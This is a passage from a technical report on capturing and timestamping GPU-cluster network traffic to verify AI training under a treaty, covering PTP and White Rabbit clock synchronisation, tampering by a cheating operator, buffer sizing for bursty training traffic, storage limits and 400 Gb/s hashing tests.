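NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, is harder to capture. It is proprietary, so a verifier would need NVIDIA's help to interpret the data. It also often runs over copper, which has no equivalent of the passive optical splitter. Cankaya explains that a copper tap would have to recover the digital signal electronically, after losses that can leave less than 1/30,000 of its original power.

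Cankaya considers two ways to do this. A retimer, a chip that receives the signal and sends out a clean copy, could send a second copy to the verifier, but current models add about 60 nanoseconds of delay at each hop. Alternatively, NVIDIA could modify its switch chips to copy sampled traffic to a monitoring port, which would not delay the live traffic. Both options need new hardware from the manufacturer, and he expects at least a year of work before production could begin.

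Google's TPU pods use optical links, but these are difficult to tap because light travels both ways along the same fibre at the same wavelength. A tap therefore needs extra components to separate the two directions. These components absorb light, and the pods' optical switches already cause much of the light loss that the link can tolerate.

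## How are timestamps made, and how are clocks at different taps kept in agreement?

A timestamp is the reading of a counter at the moment a frame passes some point in the receiver. It can be wrong because the delay between the fibre and that point varies, or because the counter is wrong. Varying delay affects every link, while counter errors matter mostly when the verifier compares links. The most demanding comparison is matching large frames by time alone, which needs clocks that agree to within about 40 nanoseconds.

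### Where to stamp a frame

In the simplest method, software reads the computer's clock when it finds a new frame in memory. By then the frame has taken time to reach memory, about 20 microseconds with CESNET's 400 Gb/s DMA engine, and has then waited for a processor core to get to it. Slides from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, report about 150 microseconds of variation when an unmodified driver sent packets at fixed intervals at line rate. The operating system and driver caused most of the worst delays. That test measured sending, but a receiving program depends on the same scheduler. Errors of this size would hardly affect the search for training steps, but 150 microseconds is nearly half of the 313-microsecond ring step. The delay also tends to grow with the load, so timestamps would be least accurate during bursts.

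A capture card copies the value of a hardware counter into each frame's record as soon as its circuits recognise the start of the frame. The frame can then wait in a buffer for a millisecond without affecting its timestamp.

Ideally, the card would read the counter when the frame reaches the fibre connector. Regev (2023), in *Complexity of accurate timestamping on Ethernet*, explains that the standard for the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) defines timestamps at the connector, while the Ethernet standard measures them further inside, past the decoding circuits. At the connector, a frame has no well-defined arrival time, because its pieces arrive on several lanes, mixed with check symbols and markers. A presentation to IEEE 802.3 (2024), the group that writes the Ethernet standard, describes the usual solution, which is to stamp the frame after it is reassembled and correct for the delay through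 the decoding circuits. The correction completely removes a constant delay of, say, 200 nanoseconds, but errors remain when the delay changes from frame to frame.

### Errors inside a 400 Gb/s receiver

Splitting a frame across lanes delays some pieces more than others, but most of this variation cancels. A piece held longer in the sender is held correspondingly less in the receiver, because the receiver has to restore the original stream. *Proposed Text for Annex 90A* (Tse, Gorshe and Hajduczenia, 2021) recommends treating the total delay as constant and assigning each end a fixed share of it.

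Error-correction check symbols behave the same way. They take up about 1.4 of every 25.6 nanoseconds on the line, so the sender's delay varies by up to that much and the receiver's delay varies in the opposite direction. On a monitor leg, the verifier's card does the same decoding as the prover's receiver, so the variation cancels there too.

Lanes of unequal length cause a constant error, because the receiver waits for the slowest lane. If one of the four monitor fibres in a 400GBASE-DR4 tap is 10 centimetres longer than the others, every timestamp is about half a nanosecond late.

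The markers that identify the lanes are harder to correct for. A frame that coincides with them moves slightly relative to its neighbours. Tse and colleagues put the possible error at 2.56 nanoseconds on a 400 Gb/s link. In *Revision Request*, De Koos (2024) asked IEEE to change the figure to 5.12 nanoseconds, the time the markers occupy on the line. The sender can also add or remove idle filler between frames, and each change shifts a frame by 0.16 nanoseconds.

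Another error arises because the incoming data and the card's logic run on different clocks, so data crossing from one to the other has to wait for the next tick. At CESNET's clock speed of 196 MHz, ticks are 5.1 nanoseconds apart. A card that timed frames only by the tick could be wrong by that much and could give three minimum-size frames the same timestamp. The card can reduce this error by also recording where each frame began within the block of data that arrived on that tick.

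In a simple design, the markers and the clock crossing could together cause an error of about 10 nanoseconds. That is small compared with the 84 nanoseconds between large frames, but several of the smallest frames can arrive within those 10 nanoseconds.

In March 2023, IEEE approved 802.3cx, an amendment to the Ethernet standard meant to reduce these errors. IEEE 802.3's *Liaison* (2021), a letter about the project, explains that the older standard left manufacturers enough freedom that two devices could account for the same varying delay differently. According to IEEE (2023), the amendment allows a choice of which point in the frame to time, and it lets equipment report delays in fractions of a nanosecond and report changes in delay as they happen. The decoding circuits can therefore signal to the timestamping circuits that a marker has just been removed.

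Most of these changes are only recommendations, because IEEE wanted to keep older equipment compatible. Regev adds that the management interface mostly does not show which options a device uses. The verifier therefore has to test each model of card. Regev's method is to send hundreds of thousands of frames of different types and sizes, with different gaps, and compare each timestamp with the frame's precise start time. A short test can still miss rare errors. Calnex acknowledges in *Paragon-neo*, a compliance page for one of its timing testers, that older software could produce errors of up to 12.8 nanoseconds at some speeds up to 100 Gb/s, sometimes hours apart.

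Timestamping is less settled for links with 200 Gb/s lanes. Some of these links reorder data to spread out bursts of errors. According to a presentation to IEEE 802.3 (2024), this could add as much as 216.8 nanoseconds of uncertainty, which the two ends can remove by following the same convention. De Koos (March 2026, *176.10*) still described part of the draft standard's instructions for calculating delays as incomplete.

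### Comparing two clocks

PTP compares a local clock with a reference clock by sending timed messages in both directions:

1. The reference sends a message at time t1, according to its own clock.
2. The local device receives it at t2, according to the local clock.
3. The local device sends a message back at t3, according to the local clock.
4. The reference receives it at t4, according to its own clock, and sends that reading to the local device.

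Suppose the local clock is ahead of the reference by θ, the first message takes time *a* to arrive, and the second takes time *b*. Then

t2 − t1 = *a* + θ

t4 − t3 = *b* − θ

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

(t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3) = 2θ + (*a* − *b*)

If the delays are equal, *a* − *b* is zero and

offset = ((t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3))/2

For example, if the local clock is 300 nanoseconds ahead and each message takes 1,000 nanoseconds, then t2 − t1 is 1,300 and t4 − t3 is 700. Half the difference is 300 nanoseconds, so the local device corrects its clock by that amount.

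If the delays in the two directions are unequal, the calculated offset is wrong by half the difference between them. Light takes about 4.9 nanoseconds to travel a metre of fibre. With 10 metres of extra fibre in one direction, the delays differ by 49 nanoseconds and the clock is wrong by about 25 nanoseconds.

Repeating the exchange doesn't remove the error, because it is the same every time. Adding the two equations gives the round-trip time, *a* + *b*, but the four timestamps don't show how it divides between the two directions. *Why Synchronized Time is a Fiction* (2026) therefore lists equal delay as an assumption of PTP. An installer can find the difference in delay by swapping the two fibres. In the example, the swap changes the calculated offset by 49 nanoseconds, half of which is the error to correct.

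Queues in switches cause much larger errors, though these vary. If a message waits behind a megabyte of other data at a 400 Gb/s port, it arrives 20 microseconds late and the calculated offset is wrong by 10 microseconds. The local device can filter out many of these errors by using only the exchanges with the shortest round trips. But training bursts may delay many messages at about the same time, so the filter has to cover a period long enough to include quiet moments.

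The timing messages also need hardware timestamps. In simulations for *Supporting Deterministic Traffic on Standard NICs* (2025), more random delay in timestamping increased PTP's offset error from 0.03 to 1.5 microseconds. NTP calculates offset the same way. *Improving Network Clock Synchronization by Marking Congestion* (2026) attributes PTP's higher accuracy to hardware support and notes that one version of NTP can also use hardware timestamps. For clocks within a cluster, *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* gives typical median errors of 50 to 100 nanoseconds with PTP and about 500 microseconds with NTP.

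### Carrying time across a data centre

A large site may have several switches between the reference clock and a tap, and PTP has two ways to deal with the delays they add.

A boundary clock is a switch that sets its own clock from the reference and then acts as the reference for the next device. Each timing message crosses only one link, so it never waits in an intermediate switch's queue. But errors accumulate from one clock to the next. The presentation to IEEE 802.3 cites the telecommunications standards body ITU-T, whose target for constant error in Class C boundary clocks is 10 nanoseconds. Ten such clocks in a row could be off by 100 nanoseconds if their errors all had the same sign, or by about 32 nanoseconds if the errors were independent and typically 10 nanoseconds each.

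A transparent clock forwards the timing message and measures how long it spent inside the switch. It adds this time to a field in the message, and the receiver subtracts it. *P4-TAS* (2025) describes a programmable switch that does this and reserves ports and queues for timing messages so that other traffic doesn't disturb them. Neither kind of clock corrects for unequal fibres.

Synchronous Ethernet distributes frequency, not time. Every Ethernet receiver recovers the sender's clock rate from the incoming signal to read the data. A Synchronous Ethernet device also uses that recovered rate to drive its own transmitter, so a whole chain of devices runs at the rate of the first. Their clocks still need PTP to agree on the time, but they no longer drift apart between PTP messages. A capture card could in principle take its frequency from the tapped signal, but the prover's equipment sets that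 frequency, so the verifier should use a separate source.

Cables from the reference clock can synchronize taps in the same room. The clock sends an electrical pulse at the start of every second, and each card resets or corrects its counter when the pulse arrives. The pulse doesn't identify which second it marks, so the card gets that from an ordinary network message. Coaxial cable delays the pulse by roughly 5 nanoseconds per metre, but if all the cables are the same length, every card is late by the same amount and the taps still agree.

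White Rabbit, developed at the physics laboratory CERN, combines several of these methods. Synchronous Ethernet first makes both ends run at the same frequency. The local device then returns the clock signal, and the reference measures how far the returning wave has shifted from the outgoing one. PTP's four timestamps give the delay to the nearest whole cycle, and the shift gives the remaining fraction of a cycle much more precisely. Both directions normally share one fibre at different wavelengths, so the two paths are the same length. The installer still has to calibrate for the slightly different speeds of the two wavelengths.

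A capture device can use White Rabbit timing without having White Rabbit built in. *Link-Free Multi-Node Timing Synchronization for Scalable Quantum Networking* (2026) describes tests in which a White Rabbit switch kept separate timing instruments in step through a common 10 MHz signal, over dedicated timing fibres.

### Measured accuracy

The best published results are far better than training detection requires, but they come from conditions very different from those in a tapped AI cluster.

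In a laboratory test, Texas Instruments (2024) compared the pulses of a PTP reference with those of an FPGA board and found that their relative timing varied by less than 2 nanoseconds in either direction. The test corrected for cable lengths and internal delays, and an installer would have to do the same at every tap.

*Unrepeated White Rabbit Time Synchronisation over a 300 km Optical Fibre Link* (Amies-King and Lucamarini, 2025) reports a White Rabbit timing error below 1 nanosecond over 300 kilometres of fibre with no amplifier along the way. *Laser Synchronisation Over One Hundred Kilometers With Stability at Picosecond Scale* (Renaux, Chiche and colleagues, 2026) reports laser timing stable to 5.5 picoseconds for half a day over a 100-kilometre link. Stability measures how little the timing changes, so a stable clock can still have a constant error.

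Fibre on a spool in a laboratory is also not exposed to the temperature changes and vibration that affect installed cable. *Telecommunications fiber-optic and free-space quantum local area networks* (2025) reports that White Rabbit's timing drifted by less than a nanosecond in five days over an installed 5-kilometre fibre at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

Prabhakar, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *An Accurate and Scalable Clock Synchronization System for Commodity Networks*, aimed to synchronise ordinary data-centre networks to tens of nanoseconds. The result closest to an AI cluster comes from Google's newest data-centre network, where Dalal and Li (2026), in *Firefly*, report clock differences of less than 10 nanoseconds between network cards. Each card repeatedly compares its clock with those of randomly chosen peers and adjusts it towards the group's time. The system discards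 exchanges with long round trips, prefers paths with similar delays in both directions, and uses transparent clocks where the switches have them.

| Method and source | Setting | Path and load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTP, Texas Instruments | Vendor's laboratory | One reference and one board | Within ±2 ns |
| White Rabbit, Renaux and colleagues | Research test | 100 km link | Stable to 5.5 ps over half a day |
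| White Rabbit, Amies-King and Lucamarini | Research test | 300 km single span | Error below 1 ns, 99.86% uptime |
| White Rabbit, *Telecommunications fiber-optic and free-space quantum local area networks* | Installed research network | 5 km dedicated fibre with no other traffic | Less than 1 ns drift in five days |
| Firefly, Dalal and Li | Operator's data-centre network | Published example six hops apart, load not given | Less than 10 ns between cards |

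Dalal and Li confirmed their result with an oscilloscope that compared pulses directly from the cards, which is stronger evidence than a clock's own estimate of its error. But Google built the system and ran the test, and averaging among peers does not guarantee a limit on the worst error. None of these results comes from independent tests of capture cards on taps during large training runs. The verifier can accept an error a hundred times larger for most tasks, but it would need its own measurements to match frames at two taps to within 40 nanoseconds.

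### When the reference is lost

If a card loses contact with the reference, its clock continues on its own oscillator, a state called holdover. The accumulated error after time *t* is

error = *y* × *t* + ½ × *D* × *t*²

where *y* is the relative frequency error at the moment of disconnection and *D* is the rate at which that frequency error grows as the oscillator ages.

A quartz oscillator in a temperature-controlled oven might start with a frequency error of one part in 10¹⁰ and age by the same amount each day. After a day, the initial error would contribute 8.6 microseconds and ageing 4.3, about 13 microseconds in total. A rubidium oscillator, which corrects its frequency against a transition in rubidium atoms, might start at one part in 10¹¹ and age by one part in 10¹² a day. After a day its error would be 0.9 microseconds. The table uses these assumed rates, which are not the specifications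 of particular products, and adds an ordinary quartz crystal with an error of one part in a million.

| Oscillator | After 1 hour | After 1 day | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quartz | 3.6 ms | 86 ms | 0.6 s |
| Quartz in an oven | 0.37 µs | 13 µs | 270 µs |
| Rubidium | 0.04 µs | 0.9 µs | 8 µs |

Finding the shortest training step permits a clock difference of 50 milliseconds, which even the ordinary crystal would take about 14 hours to reach. Comparing ring steps across links requires closer agreement. If the permitted difference is 20 microseconds, a tap that loses its reference stays within it for about 33 hours with the oven-controlled quartz and about two weeks with the rubidium oscillator. For frame matching at 40 nanoseconds, the quartz stays within the limit for about seven minutes and the rubidium for just over an hour.

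The verifier also has to know when holdover began. According to *Accurate Distributed Tracing*, PTP messages carry a code for the quality of the reference clock, which can show that the reference itself is in holdover, and each device keeps an estimate of its own offset. The individual timestamps include neither, so the capture device should save its clock's status alongside the traffic, at least whenever the status changes.

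Timestamps can also go wrong when the reference returns. If the card sets its clock back by 13 microseconds, about 155 large frames could receive times it has already given to earlier frames. It is safer to leave the counter running, record the offset, and correct the timestamps during analysis.

### Whose clock is it?

A prover who controls the time at a tap could alter the record without changing the traffic. False timestamps could reverse the apparent order of two neighbours in a ring, or make undeclared traffic seem to occur during a declared job.

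Disguising the rhythm on a single link this way is much harder. To make a training step look 1% shorter or longer, the prover would have to change the card's clock rate by 1%, which is 10,000 times the error assumed for an ordinary crystal. A card that rejects corrections larger than a few parts per million would prevent this.

Most sites would get the time from satellites. *Improving Network Clock Synchronization by Marking Congestion* reports that satellite-based reference clocks are accurate to within 40 to 100 nanoseconds of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), depending on their class. The antenna needs a clear view of the sky, so it would normally be on the prover's roof, with a cable running through the prover's building. The satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and a nearby transmitter could drown them out or imitate them with false times.

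The verifier may not need satellite time. Taps only have to agree with one another, so a rubidium clock owned by the verifier and kept in a sealed cabinet can serve as the reference for the whole site. At the assumed rates, the clock would drift about 6 milliseconds from UTC in a year without correction, which is more than accurate enough for comparing the record with the prover's declared schedule.

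The path from that clock to the taps still needs protection. PTP devices choose their reference clock by comparing announcements from the available clocks. They compare a configurable priority first, according to *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026). Without authentication, a false clock could announce a high priority and become the reference. The verifier can prevent this by fixing the choice of reference and authenticating every message.

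An attacker can delay genuine messages in one direction even if they are authenticated. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, cites delay attacks that caused PTP errors of several milliseconds, and the errors grew as the attacks continued. Blocking the messages is less effective because the device can easily detect that they have stopped.

The round-trip time limits how much clock error a delay attack can cause. Neither delay can be negative, so the error, (*a* − *b*)/2, can't exceed half the round trip. On a 200-metre timing fibre, the round trip takes about 2 microseconds. If the card rejects any longer round trip, and the attacker can't forge messages or predict their contents, the clock can be wrong by at most 1 microsecond. That is well within the accuracy of tens of microseconds needed to order ring steps.

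This is a strong reason to run separate timing fibres directly from the verifier's reference to each tap. If the timing messages instead pass through the prover's switches, queues make the normal round trip longer and more variable, which leaves more room for an attack. A transparent clock under the prover's control could also report false delays.

A prover with access to a pair of timing fibres could make one 10 metres longer and the other 10 metres shorter, which would put the clock wrong by 49 nanoseconds without changing the round-trip time. White Rabbit's single fibre makes this harder because any change in its length affects both directions, so the prover would have to insert equipment that separates the two wavelengths.

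Having three reference clocks helps the verifier find a faulty one, because the clock that differs from the other two is probably wrong. With only two, a disagreement shows that there is a problem but not which clock caused it. The references should fail in different ways. A false satellite signal would cause the same error in three receivers that share an antenna, but it would not affect a rubidium clock. States that distrust each other's satellites could compare receivers for different systems, such as the American GPS and the Chinese BeiDou.

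The captured traffic can serve as a further check. If two taps are at opposite ends of a 50-metre fibre, every frame should appear at the second tap about 245 nanoseconds after the first. The verifier can match frames by their digests and apply the PTP formula to traffic in both directions, using the prover's frames as timing messages. A sudden change in the result means one of the clocks or paths has changed.

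With three taps, A, B and C, the offsets should also add up to zero around the loop. If the measurements put B 30 nanoseconds ahead of A, C 20 ahead of B, and A 25 behind C, the sum is 25 nanoseconds. An error in one of the clocks would cancel out, so the cause must be a path with unequal delays. Ten metres of extra fibre in one direction would explain the 25 nanoseconds.

### Clock accuracy as a legal duty

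Financial regulators already require accurate clocks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017), known as RTS 25, applied from January 2018 under the EU's MiFID II rules for financial markets. Its purpose is similar to a verifier's, because authorities investigating market abuse have to put events from several trading venues in the right order. The regulation required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of UTC and record times in steps of 1 microsecond or less. For trades agreed by voice, it allowed an error of one second.

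The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) has replaced RTS 25. It keeps the 100-microsecond limit for high-frequency trading but reduces the largest permitted step to 0.1 microseconds. A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives 2 March 2026 as the start date for the new clock rules. The UK has its own version of RTS 25, according to the glossary entry in the FCA's *MiFID RTS 25*.

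Like these rules, a treaty could separate accuracy from resolution, set different limits for different activities, and require similar documentation. Venues and trading firms must be able to show how their clocks trace back to UTC, identify the exact point where the system applies a timestamp, show that this point stays the same, and review the arrangement at least once a year. Documentation for a capture card would state where in the receiver it stamps frames and how it corrects for the delays before that point.

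The numerical limit would need to be stricter for comparing timestamps between taps. Two clocks that are each within 100 microseconds of UTC can differ by up to 200 microseconds. That difference is just small enough to order ring steps 313 microseconds apart, but at 800 Gb/s the steps would be only 157 microseconds apart.

The rules also let trading firms operate and document their own clocks. Under an AI treaty, that would give too much control to a prover with a reason to cheat. Some firms can already get their time from NPL, the UK's national measurement laboratory, which offers a service designed to meet RTS 25. An AI treaty could use a similar service, although a rival state might not accept another country's national laboratory as the only source.

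## How large a buffer does bursty training traffic require?

On the live network, a receiver that falls behind can make the sender wait. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which describes a DeepSeek training cluster, mentions two ways of doing this: Priority Flow Control on RoCE networks and credits on InfiniBand. A capture device on a monitor leg can use neither, because it cannot send anything back. When frames arrive faster than it can process them, it has to store the excess or lose it.

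### One burst

Suppose data arrives at rate *a* for a time *t*, while the next stage of the device removes it at a lower rate *d*, the drain rate. The backlog grows at the difference between the two rates, so the buffer has to hold

*B* = (*a* − *d*) × *t*

The all-reduce in the worked example arrives at 50 GB/s for 39 milliseconds. A device that drains 25 GB/s needs a buffer of about 1 GB, which takes another 39 milliseconds to empty. Eight processor threads could hash about 25 GB/s at the speed Amodo Design measured for large frames.

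The average arrival rate also has to stay below the drain rate, or the backlog will keep growing until a buffer of any size overflows. One such burst every 2.95 seconds averages only 0.67 GB/s, so this training run would easily meet this condition.

The table applies the formula to faster links and to both directions at once. Each GPU sends and receives the same 1.97 GB in every case, and a single 25 GB/s drain serves all the monitor legs.

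| Link | Arrival rate | Burst length | Buffer needed | Time to empty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s, one direction | 50 GB/s | 39 ms | 1.0 GB | 39 ms |
| 400 Gb/s, both directions | 100 GB/s | 39 ms | 3.0 GB | 118 ms |
| 800 Gb/s, one direction | 100 GB/s | 20 ms | 1.5 GB | 59 ms |
| 800 Gb/s, both directions | 200 GB/s | 20 ms | 3.4 GB | 138 ms |

Doubling the link speed increases the one-direction buffer by only 50%, because the same data arrives in half the time. The buffer never has to be larger than the burst, however fast the link is. If the operator uses the faster link to send twice as much data, the burst again lasts 39 milliseconds and the one-direction buffer rises to 3 GB.

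### Bursts that follow one another

If the next burst begins before the buffer is empty, the remaining data adds to the new backlog. With gaps of 30 milliseconds instead of 39, each burst on the one-way 400 Gb/s link would leave another 0.24 GB in the buffer. A 32 GB buffer would overflow after about nine seconds.

A link can need a large buffer even if its average traffic is below the drain rate. Pipeline traffic can keep a link busy for much of a step. If a link ran at full speed for one second of every 2.95-second step, it would average 17 GB/s, well below the drain rate, but the device would need to buffer 25 GB.

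The ratio of peak to average rate is a poor guide to buffer size because, as Luangsomboon and colleagues point out, it does not capture the timescale of the peaks. A 39-millisecond burst every 2.95 seconds has the same ratio as a 3.9-second burst every 295 seconds, but the longer burst needs a hundred times the buffer. An engineer can size a buffer from recorded traffic by finding the interval, of any length, in which arrivals exceeded what the device could drain by the largest amount.

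That method only covers traffic like the recording. A prover who wants to create a gap in the capture can keep the link full, and at an excess of 25 GB/s a 32 GB buffer fills in 1.3 seconds. Only a drain rate at least equal to line rate gives complete protection. A card can come much closer to this by computing digests and slicing frames before they reach the buffer, but minimum-size frames would still produce 38 GB/s of 64-byte records, more than a 25 GB/s drain can handle.

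### Where the data can wait

A buffer needs enough bandwidth as well as enough space. During a burst in one direction of a 400 Gb/s link, data is written to memory at 50 GB/s and read out at 25 GB/s, a total of 75 GB/s. With the same read rate, capturing both directions takes 125 GB/s at 400 Gb/s and 225 GB/s at 800 Gb/s.

The table gives typical capacities. The bandwidths are nominal ratings, except the host memory figure, which Liu, Burnett and colleagues measured.

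| Where data waits | Capacity | Bandwidth, reads and writes together | Time to fill at 25 GB/s excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory inside a large FPGA | About 40 MB | More than 1 TB/s | 1.6 ms |
| Two DDR4 modules on the card | 64 GB | About 50 GB/s | 2.6 s |
| High-bandwidth memory beside the FPGA | 8 to 32 GB | 460 to 820 GB/s | 0.3 to 1.3 s |
| Host memory | 128 GB | About 130 GB/s | 5 s |
| Eight solid-state drives | 240 TB | About 56 GB/s when writing | 2.7 hours |

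Memory inside the FPGA is fast enough for any of these links, but it would fill 1.6 milliseconds into the all-reduce. It is useful for short delays, such as a pause while the host frees some space. The two DDR4 modules could hold the whole burst about 32 times over, but they can't take in data at 50 GB/s while sending it out at 25 GB/s. High-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips in the same package as the FPGA, has enough capacity and bandwidth for every case in the burst table.

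Host memory is large and cheap, but all the data has to cross the PCIe slot at line rate to get there. Each later use of the data takes up more memory bandwidth. If the card writes 50 GB/s into memory, a program reads it to compute digests, and the drives read it again, the total is 150 GB/s, more than the measured 130 GB/s. The processor's cache can avoid some of these memory accesses, but a server should not depend on it during a long burst.

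Amodo Design encountered this kind of limit on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors and 32 GB of DDR5 memory. The card's encryption engine can compute digests, but throughput levelled off at about 162 Gb/s at every packet size. The engine reads each frame from the card's memory and then writes the whole frame back with its digest. Amodo Design attributes the plateau to these two memory transfers rather than to the engine's speed. On live traffic, the card would also have to write each arriving frame into memory first.

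### The limit of storage

Solid-state drives can hold far more data, but a fully loaded link soon fills them. One direction at 400 Gb/s produces 50 GB/s, or 4.3 PB a day. A current data-centre drive writes at roughly 7 to 10 GB/s, so five to eight drives could keep up. Eight 30 TB drives would be full after 80 minutes. If the device kept overwriting them, it would write their full capacity 18 times a day, but manufacturers commonly rate such drives for one to three times a day. Cankaya mentions a commercial 100 Gb/s tap with 60 TB of built-in drives, which 400 Gb/s of traffic would fill in 20 minutes.

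Dedicated storage systems do not help much. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes an appliance that writes 155 GB/s and holds 48 drives of 30 TB. It could record three directions at full rate and would fill up in under three hours. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers and 504 GPUs, with 2 PiB of storage that can write up to 250 GB/s. Each server has eight 400 Gb/s ports for traffic between GPUs, which makes 1,008 directions across the cluster. The storage system could record five of them at full rate.

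Because real training links are idle much of the time, their average rate is below their peak. Storage fills at the average rate, but the buffer has to be large enough for the peak. The worked example would produce 58 TB a day in each direction, so the 60 TB tap could hold about a day of it.

### Sharing a device among many links

If bursts on different links began at random moments, many links could share one capture device with a small buffer, because most links are idle most of the time. In the worked example, each of the 64 GPU links is busy for 1.3% of the time in one direction, and together they average 43 GB/s in that direction. With random start times, more than four links would be busy at once only about 0.2% of the time, so a device that handled 200 GB/s would rarely lose anything.

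But these 64 GPUs take part in the same all-reduce, so their links are busy at the same time. The device would receive 3.2 TB/s for 39 milliseconds, a total of 126 GB. It would need a 118 GB buffer to hold what it couldn't drain in that time. An ordinary server has that much memory, but of the memories in the table, only the FPGA's own could accept data at anywhere near 3.2 TB/s.

It would be easier for the verifier to give every link its own receiver and 2 GB buffer, and share only the processors and drives among links. Each buffer could hold a whole burst, and the shared hardware could then empty the buffers one after another. At 200 GB/s this would take 0.63 seconds, so all the buffers would be empty well before the next training step.

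Adding links from the same job doesn't smooth the total traffic. In the 8,192-GPU example, all 128 groups of 64 sum their gradients at about the same point in the step, although pipeline stages may be slightly staggered. Links from unrelated jobs are more likely to peak at different times, and *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, notes that many congestion-control schemes deliberately interleave the bursts of concurrent training jobs. The most important case for a limit on training is a prover that devotes a whole site to one large run, and such a site has no other jobs to interleave.

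### Testing an estimate for storage links

Cankaya proposes shared capture for the links between the servers and the storage system. His example is a unit of 32 servers and 256 GPUs, with 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s, or 25.6 Tb/s in total. He estimates that the links run at 6% of capacity on average but close to 100% at peak. He suggests that a verifier that combined the traffic of several units might need capture capacity for only "12% of the average throughput", which he gives as 3 Tb/s per unit.

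The wording doesn't match the number. Average traffic would be 6% of 25.6 Tb/s, or 1.5 Tb/s, and 12% of that is only 0.18 Tb/s. He almost certainly means 12% of the installed bandwidth, which is 3.07 Tb/s. The capture device would then handle 384 GB/s, twice the average traffic.

The 6% comes from DeepSeek's figures of about 40 GB/s at peak and 3 GB/s on average, over a link that can carry 50 GB/s. According to *Fire-Flyer File System*, the documentation for DeepSeek's storage software, the peak is the rate at which inference servers, each with one 400 Gb/s network card, read stored key-value caches while answering customers. Training instead reads data and saved weights when a session starts, then periodically writes a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume after a failure.

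Checkpoints make storage links peak together. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) explains that training software writes the model's state in parallel across GPUs, in hundreds or thousands of files. Lablup analysed 406 bursts of checkpoint writing on a 60-server training run, and in 87.9% of them at least 50 servers were writing at once. Averaging traffic across links would therefore not reduce the required buffer much.

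NVIDIA's advice to customers also makes no allowance for peaks at different times. At its highest level, NVIDIA's *Storage Architecture* recommends storage that can deliver 125 GB/s to one unit and 500 GB/s to four. Lockwood lists the same figures for units of 32 servers with B200 GPUs. NVIDIA's *High Performance Storage Architecture* gives 3.91 GB/s per server, which also comes to 125 GB/s for 32.

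Whether the estimate holds therefore depends on how much data the servers move when they all peak together. The table scales published figures to 32 servers and compares them with the proposed 384 GB/s. Meta's largest Llama 3 run used up to about 2,000 servers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the run's storage had a peak throughput of 7 TB/s and that checkpoint writes saturated the storage for short periods.

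| Traffic | Per server | 32 servers together | Share of 384 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint writes, Lablup, average during bursts | 0.7 GB/s | 21 GB/s | 6% |
| Peak capacity of storage, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | About 3.5 GB/s | About 110 GB/s | 29% |
| Loading at session start, Lablup, average peak | 3.7 GB/s | 119 GB/s | 31% |
| Highest recommended read rate, NVIDIA | 3.9 GB/s | 125 GB/s | 33% |
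| Checkpoint writes, An and colleagues | Over 10.7 GB/s | Over 344 GB/s | Over 90% |
| Read stress test, *Fire-Flyer File System* | About 14.5 GB/s | About 460 GB/s | 121% |
| Inference cache reads, *Fire-Flyer File System*, peak | 43 GB/s | 1,370 GB/s | 358% |

The training figures fit because the storage system is much slower than the links combined, so the servers can't all use their full bandwidth at once. DeepSeek's checkpoints leave little margin, though. Lablup's write figure is an average over 30-second samples, so the peak could be higher. But even if a whole 1.3 TB checkpoint arrived in 18 seconds, Lablup's estimate for a typical save, it would use less than 5% of the storage links' capacity.

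The last two rows are less reassuring. The inference figure would matter only if all 32 servers peaked together, and the documentation doesn't report how often that happens. Customers' requests are less coordinated than a training step, so it is more plausible that their peaks average out. In the stress test, more than 500 servers read at the same time while training jobs ran in the background. The 180 storage servers sent data at about 80% of their links' combined capacity, so simultaneous peaks are possible on a well-built system.

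A prover could also send data directly between servers over the storage network, where the storage system's speed would not limit the transfer. Cankaya's proposal therefore forbids the prover from saturating all the storage links at once, and he expects the taps to check this. He considers the restriction minor because a server can copy a checkpoint into its own memory and then send it to storage over the next hundred training steps.

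Operators already do something similar. An and colleagues describe software that typically saves a checkpoint every five minutes, finishing each one in the background within seconds. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports a small but measurable drop in training speed during such writes. If each of Lablup's servers spread its 20 GB share of a checkpoint over a hundred steps of 2.95 seconds, it would use only 0.3% of its storage link. Loading data at the start of a session is harder to spread out because the GPUs are waiting for it. Loading already took 33 minutes on average in Lablup's cluster, and a strict limit on storage traffic could make every restart longer.

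If the prover broke the rule and filled all 128 links in one direction, data would arrive 2.8 TB/s faster than the shared device could drain it, and a 1 TB buffer would fill in about a third of a second. After that, the verifier would lose most of the traffic's contents. A simple byte counter on each link, placed before the shared device, would still record how much data had crossed and when the prover exceeded the limit.

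## What have 400 Gb/s capture devices been shown to do?

One server can receive and hash a full 400 Gb/s in one direction if the frames are large. Amodo Design measured this in July 2026, and its tests are the most direct public evidence on capture for AI verification. Vendors claim their devices can do more, up to recording both directions of a 400 Gb/s link to disk, but the available independent tests cover much slower links.

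### Hashing live traffic on a server

Amodo Design tested whether off-the-shelf parts could hash every frame on a 400 Gb/s link. It used a Dell server with a 32-core AMD processor, 128 GB of memory and an NVIDIA BlueField-3 configured as an ordinary network card. DPDK passed frames directly to a program that hashed them on many threads at once.

The tests compared three families of hash function. BLAKE3 is a general cryptographic hash that anyone can compute. SipHash and AES-GMAC require a secret key, so the prover can't calculate the digest of a piece of data without it. Someone who has the key could construct false data to match a recorded digest, but BLAKE3 would prevent this.

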